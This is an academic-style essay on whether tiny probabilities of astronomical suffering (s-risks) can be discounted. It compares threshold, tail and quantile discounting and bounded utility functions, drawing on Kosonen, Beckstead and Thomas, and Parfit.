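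Kosonen argues that people who discount small probabilities can avoid such disasters only if they consider whether they and others together have a non-negligible chance of making a difference. If this requirement is reasonable, it also applies to preventing existential catastrophes. Otherwise, probability discounting leads to collective disaster and we should reject it. Kosonen concludes that the "no difference" argument fails either way.

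One could object that a donor controls only their own donation, so the effect of everyone else's shouldn't matter. In reply, Kosonen suggests that a group may have reasons to act that carry over to its members, or that we may have to follow rules that would have good results if people generally accepted them. Evidential decision theory offers another answer. It evaluates an act partly by what it indicates about the world, and our own choice may be evidence of what similar people will choose.

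It is also unclear whom to include in the collective. If we count every distant agent who faces a similar choice, there may be almost no risks we can ignore. If we leave some out, we and they may make the same mistake as the people with the missiles.

Collective effort can make an unlikely success probable only if the individual chances are sufficiently independent. However many people pay Pascal's mugger, the chance that any of them is rewarded remains tiny, because every reward depends on whether he has magical powers. S-risk work is partly like this. Different projects can succeed independently, but all the projects aimed at a scenario are wasted if it was never going to happen. In the example above, the scenario has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so no number of contributors could reduce the risk by more than that.

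Kosonen's conclusion also depends on the threshold. The 1 in 100,000 risk reduction from $1 billion of AI safety spending is above Monton's threshold but below Buffon's. With Ord's estimate of the risk, the same 1% relative reduction would be 1 in 1,000, which is above both thresholds.

### When the evidence is too coarse

In a defence of rounding down for Rethink Priorities, Hayley Clatterbuck distinguishes known chances, such as those of coin tosses, from personal estimates. Someone who gives a new technology a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone is mostly expressing uncertainty about how the world works. Clatterbuck compares evidence to a microscope, which can't separate two points that are too close together. A weather forecaster may be able to tell a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but perhaps not 11% from 12%. Clatterbuck argues that we may sometimes treat a one-in-a-billion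 chance as zero if our evidence can't distinguish the two.

On this view, the threshold depends on the quality of the evidence. The principles of rational choice stay the same however small the probability is, but we can't apply them reliably below the threshold.

However, evidence that can't distinguish a probability from zero may not distinguish it from a higher probability either. Clatterbuck admits that this is a problem in the asteroid case. If a missile's chance of success is somewhere between zero and 1 in 900 million, treating it as zero seems reckless, because losing the planet would be so much worse than wasting a missile. Clatterbuck's best answer is that we should act on a higher probability within the range. Rounding down is easier to defend when both acting and not acting carry remote dangers, for instance if terrorists might steal the missile to steer an asteroid towards Earth.

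The defence therefore gives little support to ignoring s-risk scenarios altogether. If experts' estimates of a comparable risk range from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, the evidence supports choosing zero no better than it supports choosing 1 in 10. The defence is a stronger argument against particular projects. Suppose a project has a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing a catastrophe, but its chance of causing one could be anywhere from zero to 1 in 50 million. We don't know whether it helps or harms on balance. A donor could reasonably decline to fund it and look for work that is more clearly beneficial, without dismissing the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

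Clatterbuck's defence might also permit too much. As she notes, we can nearly always imagine a model of the world in which a given outcome is impossible. If we are permitted to act on any probability our evidence allows, we might be able to round a small probability down to zero whenever we like.

### Can an arbitrary threshold be reasonable?

Bernoulli's difficulty with 1/99 and 1/100 remains. Some arbitrariness is tolerable, since a voting age of 18 is useful even though nothing important changes on an eighteenth birthday. But Buffon's and Monton's thresholds differ by a factor of 200 billion, and for probabilities in the middle of that range, the choice of threshold can determine whether a person should work on s-risks at all.

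A threshold also causes trouble when the probabilities being compared all fall below it. Rethink Priorities imagines a choice between two free missile launchers, one with a one-in-a-billion chance of stopping an asteroid and the other with half that chance. Someone who treats both chances as zero has no reason to take the better one. Clatterbuck answers that we can stop rounding down when comparing such options. Cibinel (2023) argues that letting the threshold vary with context doesn't solve the more general problem, because any precise way of discounting leads to either fanatical verdicts or circular preferences. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, likewise argues that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities makes it much harder to choose rationally.

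Someone who still wants a threshold should at least apply it consistently. Ignoring any individual action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of making a difference would rule out most donations to s-risk research. It would also rule out voting to influence the result of many national elections, where the chance of casting the decisive vote is lower than that, and perhaps much routine aircraft maintenance.

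## Counting many rare scenarios separately or together

A threshold for ignoring small risks can't be applied until someone decides what counts as a single risk. Suppose the future could go catastrophically wrong in 1,000 mutually exclusive ways, each with a one-in-a-million chance of happening and causing 10¹² years of severe suffering. A planner who ignores anything less likely than 1 in 100,000 will ignore all of these scenarios if they are considered one at a time. But the chance that one of them happens is 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the threshold, and together they account for a billion years of expected suffering.

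The result depends even on how the planner groups the scenarios. If the planner sorts them into groups of ten, each group just reaches the threshold and all 1,000 scenarios count, but with groups of nine, none of them do.

The argument that many pathways lead to astronomical suffering depends on whether their probabilities are counted separately or together. Its defenders add up the probabilities and then ask whether the total is negligible. If each pathway's probability is below the threshold, someone who applies the threshold before adding will ignore them all.

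The same problem arises when a risk is spread over many people or many occasions. Kosonen imagines someone firing a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement and each person's chance of injury is negligible, but the bullet will very likely hit somebody. If we ignore the risk to each person, firing the gun looks good for everyone. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* discusses a risk of death of about one in a million for every 500 miles of driving, or 1 in 500 million per mile. A driver who ignored risks below 1 in 100 million and decided afresh at each mile would never wear a seatbelt, despite a lifetime chance of about 1 in 100 of dying in a crash. The essay proposes judging the policy of wearing a seatbelt as a whole instead of judging each mile separately.

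### Outcomes and states of the world

The planner in the opening example ignores unlikely outcomes, a rule that philosophers call outcome discounting. Under state discounting, we instead ignore unlikely states of the world. A state specifies everything that our choice doesn't affect. Suppose a machine draws one of a million numbered balls, and any of 1,000 balls triggers the same catastrophe. An outcome discounter takes the catastrophe into account because its total probability is 1 in 1,000, but a state discounter who treats every ball as a separate state ignores it because each ball has only a 1 in a million chance of being drawn.

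The state discounter can avoid this by merging states when the difference between them doesn't affect how well any option turns out. But Kosonen shows that which states merge then depends on which options are available. In a version of Kosonen's example adapted to harms, a machine draws a number from 1 to 100, and the planner ignores states with a probability below 2%. The entries are years of suffering.

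| Option | Number 1 | Number 2 | Numbers 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Certain | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mixed | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

When the planner compares Gamble with Certain, numbers 1 and 2 form one state with a probability of 2%, which is high enough to count. Gamble then has 20 expected years of suffering and Certain has ten, so the planner prefers Certain. When the planner compares Certain with Mixed, number 1 is a separate state with a probability of 1%. The planner ignores it and prefers Mixed, which then has one year of suffering compared with Certain's ten. When the planner compares Mixed with Gamble, numbers 1 and 2 are separate states. The planner ignores both and prefers Gamble, which then has no suffering compared with Mixed's one year. These preferences form a cycle. Comparing all three options at once avoids the cycle, but the planner then chooses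 Gamble, even though it would have chosen Certain if Mixed had not been available.

### Rules for grouping

If we group scenarios by cause, whether they count depends on how broadly we describe the causes, and we can describe them as broadly or narrowly as we like. If the 1,000 scenarios divide equally among 50 causes, each cause has a probability of 1 in 50,000 and counts, but if they divide equally among 200, each has a probability of 1 in 200,000 and none counts. We can also divide a risk by time. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen cites Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics within a century, and then considers the chance of one between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055. If every hour of the century carried the same risk, this would be about 1 in 26 million. Kosonen says it would be mad to ignore a high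 total risk because the risk in each hour is tiny, but finds it hard to see how simple discounting can avoid this.

Nobody thinks the hour matters morally, so perhaps we should merge scenarios that are morally similar. Kosonen mentions a principle of this kind from the philosopher John Broome, who treats outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one. This merges scenarios that differ only in, say, the name of the dictator. But an extra second of agony is a reason to prefer the future without it, so those two futures remain separate. With a looser standard, someone would have to decide whether each pair of scenarios is similar enough to merge, such as one in which digital minds suffer and one in which farmed animals do.

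Grouping by the amount of suffering seems less arbitrary. Kosonen considers treating outcomes as the same if and only if they are equally good. If all 1,000 scenarios contain exactly 10¹² years of suffering, the planner treats them as one outcome and takes it into account, but if each contains one second more than the last, they are separate outcomes and the planner ignores them all. Kosonen concedes in the interview that even this grouping can be too fine, since every passing second could add a little value to the world. In some cases, such as the exact point where a dart hits a board, every outcome might have a probability of zero, and then lowering the threshold wouldn't help.

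*Some thoughts on fanaticism* therefore proposes merging only outcomes of roughly similar size, for example within a factor of ten. Without this limit, a remote chance of a small harm could bring an equally remote catastrophe back into the calculation. Suppose the planner ignores probabilities below one in a million, and an option carries a 1 in 1.5 million chance of 10 million years of suffering and an equal chance of a single year. Pooled, they make a 1 in 750,000 chance of about 5 million years on average, which passes the threshold and counts as nearly seven expected years. With the size limit, the two harms stay separate and the planner ignores both.

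But the width of the bands is arbitrary too. Suppose the 1,000 scenarios are evenly spaced over six orders of magnitude. If each band covers a factor of ten, it holds about 167 scenarios, and their combined probability is far above the threshold of 1 in 100,000. If each band covers a range of only 10%, it holds about seven, and the planner ignores all 1,000 scenarios. The essay also acknowledges that merging fails in a stranger case, with two million equally likely outcomes, each a hundred times larger than the last. No two are similar enough to merge, so someone with a threshold of one in a million would ignore every possible outcome.

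### Choosing the option that can only be worse

Even if everyone agreed on how to group scenarios, outcome discounting would conflict with statewise dominance, the principle that we should prefer an option that is at least as good in every state and better in some. Suppose two policies are identical except that one adds a one-in-a-million chance of a trillion years of suffering. Dominance favors the policy without that chance, but a planner who ignores the chance is indifferent between them. Yoaav Isaacs raised dominance objections to discounting in 2016.

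Kosonen shows that letting the ignored outcomes break ties isn't enough to fix the problem. In this version for harms, the threshold is 3%, the columns show four states and their probabilities, and the entries are again years of suffering.

| Policy | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder | 10 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Harsher | 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Harsher is never better than Milder and is ten times worse in one state. But the chance of 100 years of suffering is only 1% under Milder and 2% under Harsher, so the planner deletes that outcome from both and scales up the remaining probabilities. Milder then has a 50/99 chance of ten years, or about 5.05 expected years, and Harsher has a 49/98 chance, or exactly five. The planner therefore chooses Harsher, because raising the harm in one state from ten years to 100 moved that state into the deleted outcome.

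Monton suggests adding a dominance principle to the theory, so that we never choose an option like Harsher. Beckstead and Thomas reply that the amended theory still gives implausible results when one option almost dominates another. For example, if Harsher spared someone one second of suffering in the first state, neither policy would dominate, and the planner would again be free to choose Harsher.

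Isaacs also raised a problem about sequences of choices. Smith and Monton answered that we should evaluate relevantly similar choices together, but then we have to decide which similarities are relevant.

### Cutting off the tails

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better rule, tail discounting, though they don't endorse it. It works as follows.

1. Rank all the possible outcomes of an option from worst to best.
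2. Choose a threshold, such as 1 in 10,000.
3. Starting with the worst outcome, remove outcomes until their combined probability reaches the threshold. Then do the same from the best end. If an outcome straddles the line, remove only part of its probability.
4. Scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and calculate the expected value.
5. If two options tie, use the removed outcomes to decide between them.

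With the original 1,000 scenarios and a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the planner removes ten scenarios and keeps 990. If we split every scenario into 1,000 equally likely versions, the planner removes 10,000 versions, which have the same combined probability as those ten scenarios. If we merge all the scenarios into one outcome, the planner removes a hundredth of its probability. In each case, expected suffering falls from a billion years to about 990 million. How we divide the scenarios no longer affects the result, because the calculation uses only the ranking and the total probability at each level.

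Tail discounting also correctly ranks Milder above Harsher. With 3% removed from each end, both policies have about 5.1 expected years of suffering, so they are ranked by the tie-breaker.

### What the cut removes

Although tail discounting doesn't depend on how we describe outcomes, it does depend on how we rank them, which is why it can spare extinction but always removes the worst suffering first. If there is a 1% chance of a future worse than extinction, a planner who removes the worst 1 in 10,000 never gets as far as extinction, however unlikely extinction is. (Someone who ranks futures only by how little suffering they contain might put early extinction near the best end, where the other cut could remove it.)

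The share of expected suffering that the planner leaves out depends on how widely suffering varies between possible futures. The table gives this share for a lognormal distribution, where σ measures the spread.

| σ | Dropping the worst 1 in 10,000 | Rounding the worst 1 in 10,000 | Dropping the worst one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 24% | 16% | 4% |
| 4 | 61% | 51% | 23% |
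| 6 | 99% | 98% | 89% |

Dropping the tail means deleting the futures beyond the cut-off from the calculation. Rounding it means keeping them but counting each as only as bad as the future at the cut-off. Kosonen discusses a rounding rule under the name "stochastic discounting". Rounding always leaves out less of the expected suffering, but the choice between the two matters less than the spread or the threshold. If suffering spans about six orders of magnitude, as Baumann suggests, the spread σ is between 2.3 and 3.5, and dropping the worst 1 in 10,000 futures leaves out between 8% and 42% of the expected suffering.

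Even at σ = 4, a planner who drops the tail can still focus on very bad futures, because the worst 1% account for about 88% of the remaining expected suffering.

Preventing the most extreme futures also keeps some value. Suppose one of the 1,000 scenarios would cause 10¹⁸ years of suffering, the others would cause 10¹² years each, and the threshold is 1 in 100,000. Preventing the extreme scenario would avert a trillion years of suffering in expectation. The planner has already removed that scenario, but if a project prevents it, the planner removes one of the others in its place. The planner therefore credits the project with averting a million years, a millionth of its full value.

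A project that halved the suffering in the extreme scenario without making that scenario less likely would get credit only as a tie-breaker, even though it would avert about 500 times as much expected suffering as eliminating the other 999 scenarios. This seems a serious flaw, since making the worst outcomes less severe might sometimes be easier than preventing them.

Tail discounting can also fail in the kind of case it was meant to handle. Kosonen points out that a tail discounter may still have to pay Pascal's mugger if there is a reasonable chance of an equally large reward for some unrelated reason. Similarly, suppose there is already a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10¹² years of suffering. If a stranger threatens to cause that much suffering, with a one-in-ten-billion chance that the threat is real, the planner counts all 100 expected years that the threat adds.

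One remedy is to apply the cutoff to the changes an option makes from some baseline, rather than to whole futures. But Kosonen notes that rounding changes must sometimes conflict with stochastic dominance, the principle that we should prefer an option if it is at least as likely as the alternative to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some.

### Paying to be locked in

Kosonen's main objection to tail discounting is that someone could exploit people who use it. In a version of the objection about harms, a planner ignores the worst and best 1% of outcomes. There is a 2% chance that the planner will have to choose between a day of suffering for certain and a coin toss between a million years of suffering and none. Otherwise there will be no suffering. Once faced with this choice, the planner would take the day, as any sensible person would.

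In advance, however, a plan to toss the coin has only a 1% overall chance of disaster, and the planner removes all of it. A plan to take the day has a 2% chance of a day of suffering, and the cut removes only half of that chance, leaving about 15 minutes of expected suffering. The planner therefore prefers the coin toss, no matter how many years of suffering the disaster would cause.

Now someone offers to commit the planner to the coin toss in exchange for one extra minute of suffering, whatever happens. The planner accepts, because they know they would otherwise choose the day, and one minute is better than 15. But they could have avoided the extra minute by refusing the offer and tossing the coin anyway.

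One reply is that the planner should be resolute, planning to toss the coin and sticking to the plan. Kosonen finds this untenable because it would mean accepting a 50% chance of a million years of suffering when a single day of suffering was available, and in similar cases the chance of disaster could be close to 100%. The problem also arises without an exploiter, since a planner who could make the commitment for free would do so, which already seems irrational.

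### Near the threshold and far from it

Beckstead and Thomas object that tail discounting gives bizarre advice about probabilities near the threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000, the planner prefers a 0.99 in 10,000 chance of 10⁸⁰ years of suffering to a 1.01 in 10,000 chance of one year. The planner also behaves like a fanatic just above the threshold, because if there is no limit to how bad suffering can be, a 1.1 in 10,000 chance of a large enough catastrophe outweighs any certain harm.

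*Some thoughts on fanaticism* follows Monton in proposing that the weight given to a probability should fall smoothly to zero as the probability approaches the threshold. This removes the sudden jump, but a catastrophe whose probability keeps any weight can still outweigh a certain harm if it is large enough. Beckstead and Thomas say smoothing wouldn't change any of their arguments.

Tarsney's objection concerns probabilities far from the threshold. A planner who ignores the worst 1 in 10,000 outcomes still gives full weight to a research project that lowers a 10% risk of catastrophe by 10⁻¹².

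Tarsney describes another rule, quantile discounting, that ignores such small changes. We rank each option's outcomes from worst to best and compare them at each percentile. If one option is better only over a range of percentiles narrower than the threshold, and a second is better over a wide enough range, we choose the second, however large the differences are. A clinic that is certain to prevent some suffering improves the outcome at every percentile. The project does better than the clinic only over a range 10⁻¹² wide, so we choose the clinic, however bad the catastrophe would be.

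Quantile discounting leads to circular preferences. With a threshold slightly above 25%, a quantile discounter would accept all four trades in Tarsney's cycle argument and end up with more suffering for certain. Circular preferences are the second problem in Cibinel's dilemma. Tail discounting has the first, which is fanatical verdicts.

Quantile discounting also has a grouping problem, but it concerns actions. In the Rethink Priorities asteroid case, firing one missile costs money, so it makes the outcome slightly worse at nearly every percentile. It makes the outcome better only over a range about a billionth wide. If each person applies the rule to their own missile, nobody fires, even though the rule favors firing when applied to all the missiles together.

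## Whether the badness of suffering has a limit

One standard way to avoid fanaticism is to discount small probabilities. The other is to give every probability its full weight but limit how bad an outcome can be. If no catastrophe can be worse than some fixed limit, a small enough chance of one can't outweigh a substantial certain harm.

### How a lower bound works

Let S be the number of years of severe suffering in an outcome. A simple bounded value function is

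u(S) = −B(1 − e^(−S/B))

When S is far below B, u(S) is almost exactly −S, so each year counts almost in full. As S grows, u(S) approaches −B but never reaches it. More suffering is always worse, but eventually only by a tiny amount. If B is a trillion (10¹²) years, the billionth year of suffering still counts 99.9% as much as the first, but after five trillion years an extra year counts less than 1% as much.

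A catastrophe with probability p can never weigh more than p × B, however large it is. If B is 10¹² years of suffering, a 1 in 1,000 risk can weigh as much as 10⁹ years of certain suffering, and a 10⁻²⁰ risk can weigh at most 10⁻⁸ years, or about a third of a second. Someone with this value function would rather take a one-in-two-billion risk of any amount of suffering than accept a thousand years of it for certain, so they are not a negative fanatic.

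Beckstead and Thomas show that for people who maximise expected value, rejecting negative fanaticism is equivalent to accepting a lower bound on value. Badness has no bound if, for any harm and any number n, some other harm is more than n times as bad. A catastrophe with probability p outweighs a sure harm if the catastrophe is more than 1/p times as bad. Such a catastrophe always exists if badness has no bound, but a bound rules it out once p is small enough.

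A bounded function still gives some weight to every risk, however small, including the threat from Pascal's mugger. If Pascal gives the mugger a one in 10 quadrillion chance of carrying out a threat of vast suffering, the threat counts for at most 10⁻⁴ years of suffering, or about 53 minutes. Kosonen points out that this protection may fail if the mugger keeps returning with the same offer. At 53 minutes a visit, Pascal would lose a year over 10,000 visits.

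### Gambling near the bound

The main drawback of the bound appears when a great deal of suffering is already likely. Consider a choice between 2B of suffering for certain and an 80% chance of 100B. The certain harm has a value of −0.86B and the gamble about −0.80B, so the agent takes the gamble, although its expected suffering is 40 times as great. The agent would make the same choice if the 100B were any larger amount. An agent facing a certain 5B would accept a 99% chance of any amount of suffering for a 1% chance of none.

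The same pattern appears when a catastrophe is already on its way. Suppose 100B of suffering is coming, and one project has a 90% chance of reducing it to 5B while another has a 1% chance of preventing it entirely. Such an agent would value the first project at about 0.006B and the second at 0.01B, so it would choose a 1% chance of preventing all the suffering over a 90% chance of preventing 95% of it.

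This is the risk-seeking that Beckstead and Thomas object to. A bounded function can lead to odd choices even when the probabilities aren't near some threshold, such as at 80% or in a coin toss. In one of Kosonen's cases, a coin toss leads to many unhappy lives on heads and a lollipop for one person on tails. An alternative leads to far more unhappy lives on heads and lollipops for two people on tails. If the smaller number of unhappy lives is already close enough to the bound, the second lollipop outweighs all the extra misery. With B at a trillion years and 100B of suffering on heads, any amount of further suffering on heads counts for less than a billionth of a second.

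### Suffering in the past and far away

If the bound applies to all the suffering in the world, then past suffering uses up some of it. Suppose 30 trillion years of severe suffering have occurred and B is still one trillion. Then all further suffering, however much there is, counts for about 34 days. Someone weighing suffering against a separately measured good, such as knowledge or justice, would have almost no reason to prevent more of it. Since an s-risk involves far more suffering than Earth's whole history, people who count past suffering and still want s-risks to matter need a bound well above the historical total.

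With the exponential formula, though, known past suffering doesn't affect how options rank if they differ only in how much suffering they add, because it shrinks every further harm by the same factor. Most other bounded functions lack this property. Under u(S) = −BS/(B + S), for example, an agent in a world with no past suffering prefers a 40% chance of 100B of suffering to a certain 2B. If 10B has already happened, the agent prefers the certain additional 2B.

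Uncertainty about suffering in the past or in distant places causes problems even for the exponential formula. In a case adapted from an argument by Beckstead and Thomas, there is a 50% chance that a distant galaxy contains 30 trillion years of suffering, which nobody here can affect. One policy adds 3 × 10²⁵ years of suffering on Earth if the galaxy contains that suffering. Another adds 30 trillion years on Earth, but only if the galaxy contains none and a separate one-in-a-trillion accident happens. The first policy is a trillion times as likely to cause suffering, and would cause a trillion times as much. But with B at a trillion years, the formula counts the first policy as only 17 days of suffering and the second as half a year, so an agent who follows it chooses the first.

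A bound can also encourage bets on tiny probabilities, which it was supposed to discourage. Suppose historians are almost certain that the past contained 30 trillion years of suffering, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that the records are wrong and it contained hardly any. One project prevents a million years of suffering if the records are right, and another prevents ten years if they are wrong. The first is discounted because so much suffering has already occurred, and counts for about three seconds of suffering. The second is discounted because it is so unlikely to help, but still counts for about five minutes. An agent who accepts the bound would therefore choose the second project, even though the first will almost certainly prevent a hundred thousand times as much suffering as the second could.

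One possible remedy is to apply the bound only to the difference a choice makes, but then the ranking of the same options, with the same consequences, depends on what we treat as the default. If the default is no suffering, the agent prefers an 80% chance of 100B to a certain 2B, as before. If the default is a certain 100B, the agent prefers the certain 2B, because it is sure to prevent 98B, while the gamble has only a 20% chance of preventing anything.

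### Better for no one and worse for some

Many people who worry about s-risks add up suffering across individuals, so that twice as many equally miserable lives are twice as bad. They could rank outcomes this way and still apply a bounded utility function to the total when comparing prospects. Kosonen proves that this combination conflicts with Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that a prospect is better if it is better for some people and at least as good for everyone else.

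For example, if a coin lands heads, a large group of people will suffer for 30 trillion years in total, whatever we do. If it lands tails, they won't suffer. We must choose whether Alice suffers for one year on tails or for ten years on heads, and our choice affects no one else. The second option is worse for Alice whatever her attitude to risk, because the chances are equal and the suffering lasts ten times as long. But with B at a trillion years, and after weighting by probability, her year on tails counts for six months and her ten years on heads count for less than a thousandth of a second. The bounded theory therefore recommends the second option, even though it is worse for Alice and doesn't benefit anyone else.

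Kosonen's general proof, which doesn't depend on the exponential formula, concerns a choice between leaving Alice as she is and taking a fair gamble that would raise or lower her well-being by the same fixed amount. If society should always be willing to take the gamble, however well or badly off everyone else is, then each equal gain in total well-being must add at least as much utility as the one before, so utility has no upper limit. If society should always be willing to refuse it, then each equal loss must subtract at least as much utility as the one before, so utility has no lower limit. If utility has both limits, society's ranking of the two options must therefore change with how well off other people are, even though the options are the same for Alice.

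The conflict is awkward for utilitarians because of a theorem the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If expected utility theory governs what is good for each person and what is good overall, and Ex Ante Pareto holds, then overall utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Many philosophers regard this as one of the best arguments for adding up well-being across people. Anyone who adds up well-being and then bounds the result has to reject one of the theorem's premises. Discounting small probabilities can also violate Ex Ante Pareto, so Kosonen doesn't conclude that we should do that instead. The conflict will bother people less if they agree with Tarsney that we shouldn't compare prospects person by person.

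### Parfit's two hells

It may be easier to believe in a limit on the value of happiness than in a limit on the badness of suffering. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considered a theory that limits the value of happiness but not the badness of suffering. The theory was partly a response to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of at least ten billion people with an excellent quality of life, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. This follows if we add up whatever makes lives worth living. We can avoid it by holding that, within any period, extra happy lives can add only so much value.

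Even if each additional life adds less value than the last, the total may have no limit. If successive lives add 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total never exceeds 2. If they add 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit, but very slowly. The same is true of harms. If the badness of successive miserable lives followed the second series, a 1 in 1,000 chance of about 10⁴³⁴ miserable lives would be as bad as one such life for certain. Someone who held this view would be a fanatic in principle, but would almost never act like one because the numbers required are so large.

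In 1983 the philosopher Thomas Hurka proposed a related view, on which additional people add less value the larger the population already is. This has some appeal for happy lives, because the first thousand people seem to add something that another thousand do not add to a population of trillions, but it has less appeal when the additional people are in agony.

Parfit uses two imaginary hells to test whether the badness of suffering has a limit. In Hell One, ten innocent people each suffer great agony for fifty years. In Hell Two, ten million innocent people each suffer equal agony for fifty years minus a day. Parfit thinks Hell Two is plainly worse, because it contains nearly a million times as much suffering. To deny this, we would have to hold that extra suffering stops mattering above a certain limit. He finds that view much more implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion, and holds that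 one more person's agony is just as bad however many others are suffering.

Defenders of a high bound can agree with Parfit about these two hells. With B at a trillion years, Hell One counts for 500 years and Hell Two for about 500 million, as they would without a bound. If 30 trillion years of suffering had already occurred, Hell Two would still be worse, but only by the equivalent of about 25 minutes. Parfit's objection is strongest in that case, because the ten million people would suffer just as much, and suffering long ago does not seem to make their agony less important.

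Beckstead and Thomas share Parfit's doubts about a lower limit. They also doubt that the value of extra happy years is limited, but recognise that some philosophers think it is, notably Bernard Williams, who argued that an endless life would eventually become tedious. Happiness may depend on novelty and unfinished projects, which can run out, while agony depends on neither. Even if this shows that the value of happiness within one life has a limit, it doesn't show the same for happiness across many lives, since a new person can enjoy things that others are tired of.

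### Fanatical about suffering but not about bliss

Suppose we set a limit on happiness but not on suffering. If H is the number of years of happiness and A is the upper limit, one such function is

v = A(1 − e^(−H/A)) − S

No utopia can then be worth more than A, however large or long-lived. But even a tiny chance of suffering outweighs every possible utopia if the amount of suffering is large enough. If A is 10¹², for example, a 10⁻²⁰ chance of 10³³ years of suffering has an expected badness of 10¹³, ten times the limit on happiness. Someone with this value function would prefer an empty universe to a near-certain utopia that carried this risk.

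They wouldn't be fanatical about bliss, because a 10⁻²⁰ chance of utopia could never outweigh more than a third of a second of suffering, however good the utopia. In ordinary cases they would still trade happiness against suffering almost one for one, unlike people who think no amount of happiness can compensate for certain kinds of suffering.

Oddly, the function also implies that many copies of a good world can be terrible taken together. A world with 10⁹ years of suffering and 10¹⁰ years of happiness is good, because the happiness counts almost in full. Ten thousand copies of it contain 10¹³ years of suffering and 10¹⁴ years of happiness, but the happiness can't count for more than 10¹², so the total is terrible.

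Parfit noticed that the combined theory had a similar implication, which he called the Ridiculous Conclusion. A vast population living much better than we do could be worse than ten billion people living about as well as we do. This is because each excellent life would include some intense suffering, and the value of happiness would already have reached its limit. Parfit suggested not counting suffering against an additional life that is worth living overall. The badness of suffering in lives not worth living would still have no limit.

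This remedy works for excellent lives with a few bad episodes, but not for a future in which a minority of lives are miserable. In Althaus and Gloor's example, there are 10²⁵ unhappy lives and 10³⁵ happy ones, or ten billion happy lives for each unhappy one. If all possible happiness could offset at most 10²⁰ unhappy lives, this future would contain 100,000 times as much misery as happiness could offset, no matter how many happy lives it contained.

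We can also keep the asymmetry without the problem of copies by first subtracting suffering from happiness, and then limiting the utility of the result only when it is positive. Ten thousand copies of a good world are then better than one. However, small risks of vast suffering can still outweigh any utopia, and an agent with this utility function still faces the problems of negative fanaticism, including gambles that are worse than all of their possible outcomes.

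### Bounding value or bounding utility

The formula for u can be read in two ways, which Beckstead and Thomas distinguish. On one reading, it measures how bad suffering is, so the trillion-and-first year of agony is less bad than the first. Parfit rejects this claim. On the other reading, every year is equally bad, and the formula describes an attitude to risk. Expected utility theory allows this, because it requires people to maximise the average of some utility function but doesn't require that function to be proportional to value.

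The second reading lets someone agree with Parfit about the hells and still reject negative fanaticism, but it recommends the same choices as the first. The agent still takes an 80% chance of 100B over a certain 2B, and must now call this rational while accepting that the extra suffering is enormously worse rather than hardly worse. People may be entitled to an unusual attitude to risk when only their own future is at stake, but it is harder to see why they could impose such gambles on trillions of others.

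Philosophers also disagree about whether an attitude to risk can take the form of a bounded utility function. The philosopher Lara Buchak instead treats attitudes to risk as adjustments to the weight given to probabilities. On Buchak's theory, every probability above zero keeps some weight. Even if a 10⁻²⁰ risk were given a weight of only 10⁻⁴⁰, a catastrophe involving more than 10⁴³ years of suffering would still outweigh the certainty of a thousand years. Beckstead and Thomas therefore argue that, on this theory, even extreme attitudes to risk can't prevent fanaticism unless value is also bounded.

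The main theoretical argument for bounded utility applies equally to happiness and suffering. Continuity, a standard axiom of expected utility theory, implies that a modest harm is worse than some small enough chance of a catastrophe with no harm otherwise. The St Petersburg gamble, with years of suffering as its payoffs, violates this axiom if utility has no lower bound. Its expected badness is infinite, so even a one-in-a-trillion chance of playing it is worse than any finite harm. The same gamble with happy years violates the axiom if utility has no upper bound. Kosonen concludes that standard versions of expected utility theory require both bounds.

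This is a good reason to be suspicious of limiting the value of happiness but not the badness of suffering. Someone who limits the value of happiness to escape the St Petersburg gamble has the same reason to limit the badness of suffering. But the argument depends on gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, and someone could reasonably reject Continuity for those gambles rather than accept that ten million people's agony matters less because of what happened in another galaxy.

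Rejecting both bounds keeps the simple utilitarian idea that helping n people equally is n times as good as helping one. It also avoids the conflict with Ex Ante Pareto in Alice's case and the dependence on remote history. But it leads to fanaticism about both happiness and suffering. Tiny chances of astronomical happiness would then weigh against tiny chances of astronomical suffering, and the case for prioritizing s-risks would depend on which was larger in expectation.

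A limit on the badness of suffering itself seems very hard to defend. A bound on utility is more defensible if it is so high that extreme risk-seeking appears only in cases far beyond anything we can predict. A bound that high hardly restricts ordinary work on s-risks.

### How high the bound must be

As in the earlier clinic example, the break-even bound is roughly the certain benefit divided by the change in the catastrophe's probability. A donation that lowers the risk by one in 10 billion (10⁻¹⁰) beats preventing 1,000 years of suffering for certain if B is above 10¹³. If it lowers the risk by only 10⁻²⁰, B has to be above 10²³.

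A higher bound may be necessary to favour extreme s-risks over more moderate ones. Suppose a moderate catastrophe has a 1% chance of causing 10¹⁵ years of suffering, and an extreme one has a one-in-a-million chance of causing 10²⁵. Without a bound, the extreme catastrophe accounts for a million times as much expected suffering. With a bound, it matters more only if B is above about 10¹⁹, or 10,000 times the size of the moderate catastrophe, because the moderate catastrophe is 10,000 times as likely.

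The following table shows what happens across a distribution of possible futures when no future can count as worse than some multiple of the median future. It assumes the distribution is lognormal with σ = 4. Suffering counts in full up to the limit, and any suffering beyond it adds nothing.

| Cap, relative to the median future | Share of expected suffering that still counts | Share of the counted suffering in the worst 1% of futures |
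|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 3% | 13% |
| 10,000 times | 8% | 42% |
| 100,000 times | 20% | 76% |
| 1 million times | 39% | 88% |
| No cap | 100% | 95% |

If badness is capped at a million times the median, most of the original expected suffering no longer counts, but the worst 1% of futures still account for nearly all of what remains. A planner could accept this cap and still focus on very bad futures. The planner would have to give ordinary futures much more attention if the cap were 1,000 times the median.

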